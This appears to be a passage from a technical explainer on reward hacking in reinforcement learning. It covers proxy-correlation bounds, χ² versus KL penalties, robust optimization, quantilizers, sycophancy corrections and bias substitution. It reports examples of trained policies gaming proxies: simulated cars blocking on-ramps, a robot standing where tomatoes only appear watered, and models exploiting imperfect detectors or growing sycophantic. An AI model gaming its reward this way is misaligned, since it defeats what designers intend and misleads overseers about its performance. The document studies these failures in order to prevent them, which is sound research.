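A heavy-tailed proxy can give a stronger guarantee than a normal one with the same correlation. If U follows a power law with tail index 2.5 and r is 0.9, the top 1% gain at least 1.86, and some gain is guaranteed until the selected fraction falls to about one in 10,000. More of the proxy's variance lies in its highest scores, so a high correlation is harder to achieve if those scores are wrong. For the same reason, a sample that misses the highest scores can give a very poor estimate of the correlation. With a tail index of 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the bound does not apply.

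If the correlation is low, the chooser can still secure a small gain by giving up the cutoff and drawing an option at random, with chances proportional to the scores. Suppose U is measured on a scale that has no negative values. The passing-probability identity, with the score in place of the chance of passing, then gives

true gain = Cov(V, U) / E[U].

If items are selected with probability proportional to their scores, the expected gain in true value can be calculated exactly from the correlation r between score and true value, whatever the form of the dependence. With an average score of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and r = 0.3, the gain is 0.12 standard deviations of true value. Keeping the top half of items at the same correlation could instead lower average true value by up to 0.34 standard deviations, if the scores are roughly normal.

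### Staying close to a trusted starting point

Laidlaw and colleagues use their theorem to design a penalty for reinforcement learning. They start from a base policy, a way of behaving that people already find acceptable, and define a proxy as a reward that correlates with true reward under that policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy produced, which is equivalent to a negative true gain.

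One method trains the policy on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The χ² divergence compares how often the trained and base policies are in each situation and take each action there. The usual penalty in language-model training instead uses the KL divergence and compares only the actions chosen in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change when only actions are compared, but it gradually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

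KL divergence also increases less than χ² divergence when a policy makes rare, extreme errors more common. Suppose errors follow a power law with tail index 3 and minimum 1, so that one in a billion exceeds 1,000. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time raises the average error by about 15. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15, but its χ² divergence is 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five tasks. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on total commuting time. After unrestrained training, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other drivers stuck. In the chatbot task, a small reward model provided the proxy and a larger one the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and in a pandemic simulation it left out political costs. In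 the fifth task, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid and can stand in a place where all of them appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and diabetes in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
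| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with true reward under the base policy, and optimizing it without a penalty lowered true reward. The evidence is fairly strong for comparing situations as well as actions, but weaker for choosing χ² over KL. The difference for the chatbot is within the variation between runs, and a KL penalty on situations did best in the pandemic task, at −10.24. The reported figures also use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer could not observe in practice. However, the χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

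The main practical restriction, raised in a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, is that the trained policy cannot make any outcome enormously more likely than the base policy did. The method is therefore probably useful only if the base policy is already capable. Suppose the base policy produces an excellent plan once in a million attempts, and the goal of training is to raise that to half the time. The χ² divergence is then about 250,000, and with r = 0.9 the average score would have to rise by more than 218 standard deviations to guarantee a gain.

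Other guarantees do not use the correlation. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, 2024) drops the assumption of independence and shows that if V is light-tailed, a policy with a small enough KL divergence from the base policy has nearly the same average true value, regardless of how error depends on value. If V is heavy-tailed, this guarantee fails and true value could go to minus infinity.

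*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also mentions quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction s of options drawn from a trusted distribution. Its average harm is limited even if an adversary chooses the errors. If the options cause an average harm of h, and none causes negative harm, the selected ones cause at most h/s on average, because their harm cannot exceed the total. At s = 1%, the limit is a hundred times the original average harm, so it is reassuring only if options drawn at random are very safe.

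### Training against the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* treats training as a game instead of adding a penalty to the proxy. An adversary picks the true reward that is worst for the current policy, among all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the starting policy. The policy then learns to do well on that reward. The adversary's best choice is to assign low true reward to whatever the trained policy does much more often than the starting policy, after subtracting the part of the increase that the proxy score explains. The subtraction is needed because the true reward must keep its correlation with the proxy.

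This approach optimizes the exact bound. In five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They also had higher average rewards and varied less across a wide range of correlations. The worst-case advantage is partly expected, since the method trains for it. The average rewards are more informative because they show that the extra caution did not simply reduce performance.

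The designer still has to choose r, and a lower value produces a more cautious policy that relies less on the proxy. The method also gives no guarantee for behavior that the starting policy never shows, where the adversary could make the true reward arbitrarily bad.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This gives the adversary fewer options, and the weights it chooses show which features would do the most damage if the proxy had misjudged them. However, the results depend heavily on this assumption, because the sum can't include a harmful feature that nobody has listed.

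### Penalizing a known bias

Sometimes the designer knows which feature the proxy wrongly rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest correction that stops training from making a language model agree more often with users' false beliefs. The corrected policy is the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. Subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer makes ordinary training produce this policy.

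Let m₁ be the average of e^(βU), the weight that training gives an answer with score U, over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. If m₁ is larger, agreement becomes more common. A penalty of λ multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the two balance when

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀).

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. Otherwise the agreement rate stays exactly what it was before training, and training still favors high scores within each group of answers.

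In the earlier model where 80% of answers are right but wrong ones have more variable scores, the same formula gives the penalty on wrong answers needed to keep accuracy from falling. This penalty is zero up to β = 2/3 and 1.5β − 1 above that, so it is 0.5 at β = 1 and 2 at β = 2. A designer who chose the penalty for β = 1 but then trained at β = 2 would get 17% accuracy, compared with 7% without a penalty and 80% with the right one.

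The penalty's effect depends on how well the detector identifies bad answers. If the detector in this model misses one wrong answer in twenty at random, the full penalty at β = 2 leaves accuracy at 52%. Accuracy is lower if it tends to miss the most persuasive wrong answers. To penalize agreement, the detector must judge whether an answer endorses the user's view, which can be hard when the answer does so through selective framing. The designer must also know which users are mistaken, since the penalty applies only to prompts that express a false belief. According to the paper, a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

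Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper proposes a single penalty that keeps the average agreement rate from rising. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The paper did not test its formula, so nobody yet knows whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

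### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a Skywork reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every hundred tokens to counter the reward model's preference for length. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

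In the normal feature model, removing one error from the score can lower the true gain even when the features are unrelated. Let the score be U = q + f + g, where q is quality, f is length and g is confident tone, all independent with variance 1. Suppose length doesn't affect true value but unwarranted confidence reduces it, so that V = q − 1.5g. The top 1% by score average 1.54 on each feature, which gives a true gain of −0.77. If the designer removes length from the score, the averages for quality and confidence both rise to 1.88, and the true gain falls to −0.94, because length had been noise that weakened selection for both. If each unit of confidence reduced true value by only 0.5, the same correction would raise the true gain from 0.77 to 0.94. If short answers also tend to sound more confident, a length penalty directly selects for confidence.

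Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably determine whether such a correction has succeeded, moved the problem to another feature or overcorrected, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on the answers the model produces after training on the corrected reward, and two corrections that look identical on the old answers can lead to very different new ones. The correlation r has the same weakness because it also describes the population before optimization.

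Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. The methods may have worked, but their tests could not have revealed this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward with at least two different starting models, by training or best-of-N, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They prove that tests on the optimized answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it if the tests track true reward and the other features. An answer key is enough to track true reward on trivia questions, but for open-ended requests, somebody has to judge the new answers more reliably than the reward model does.
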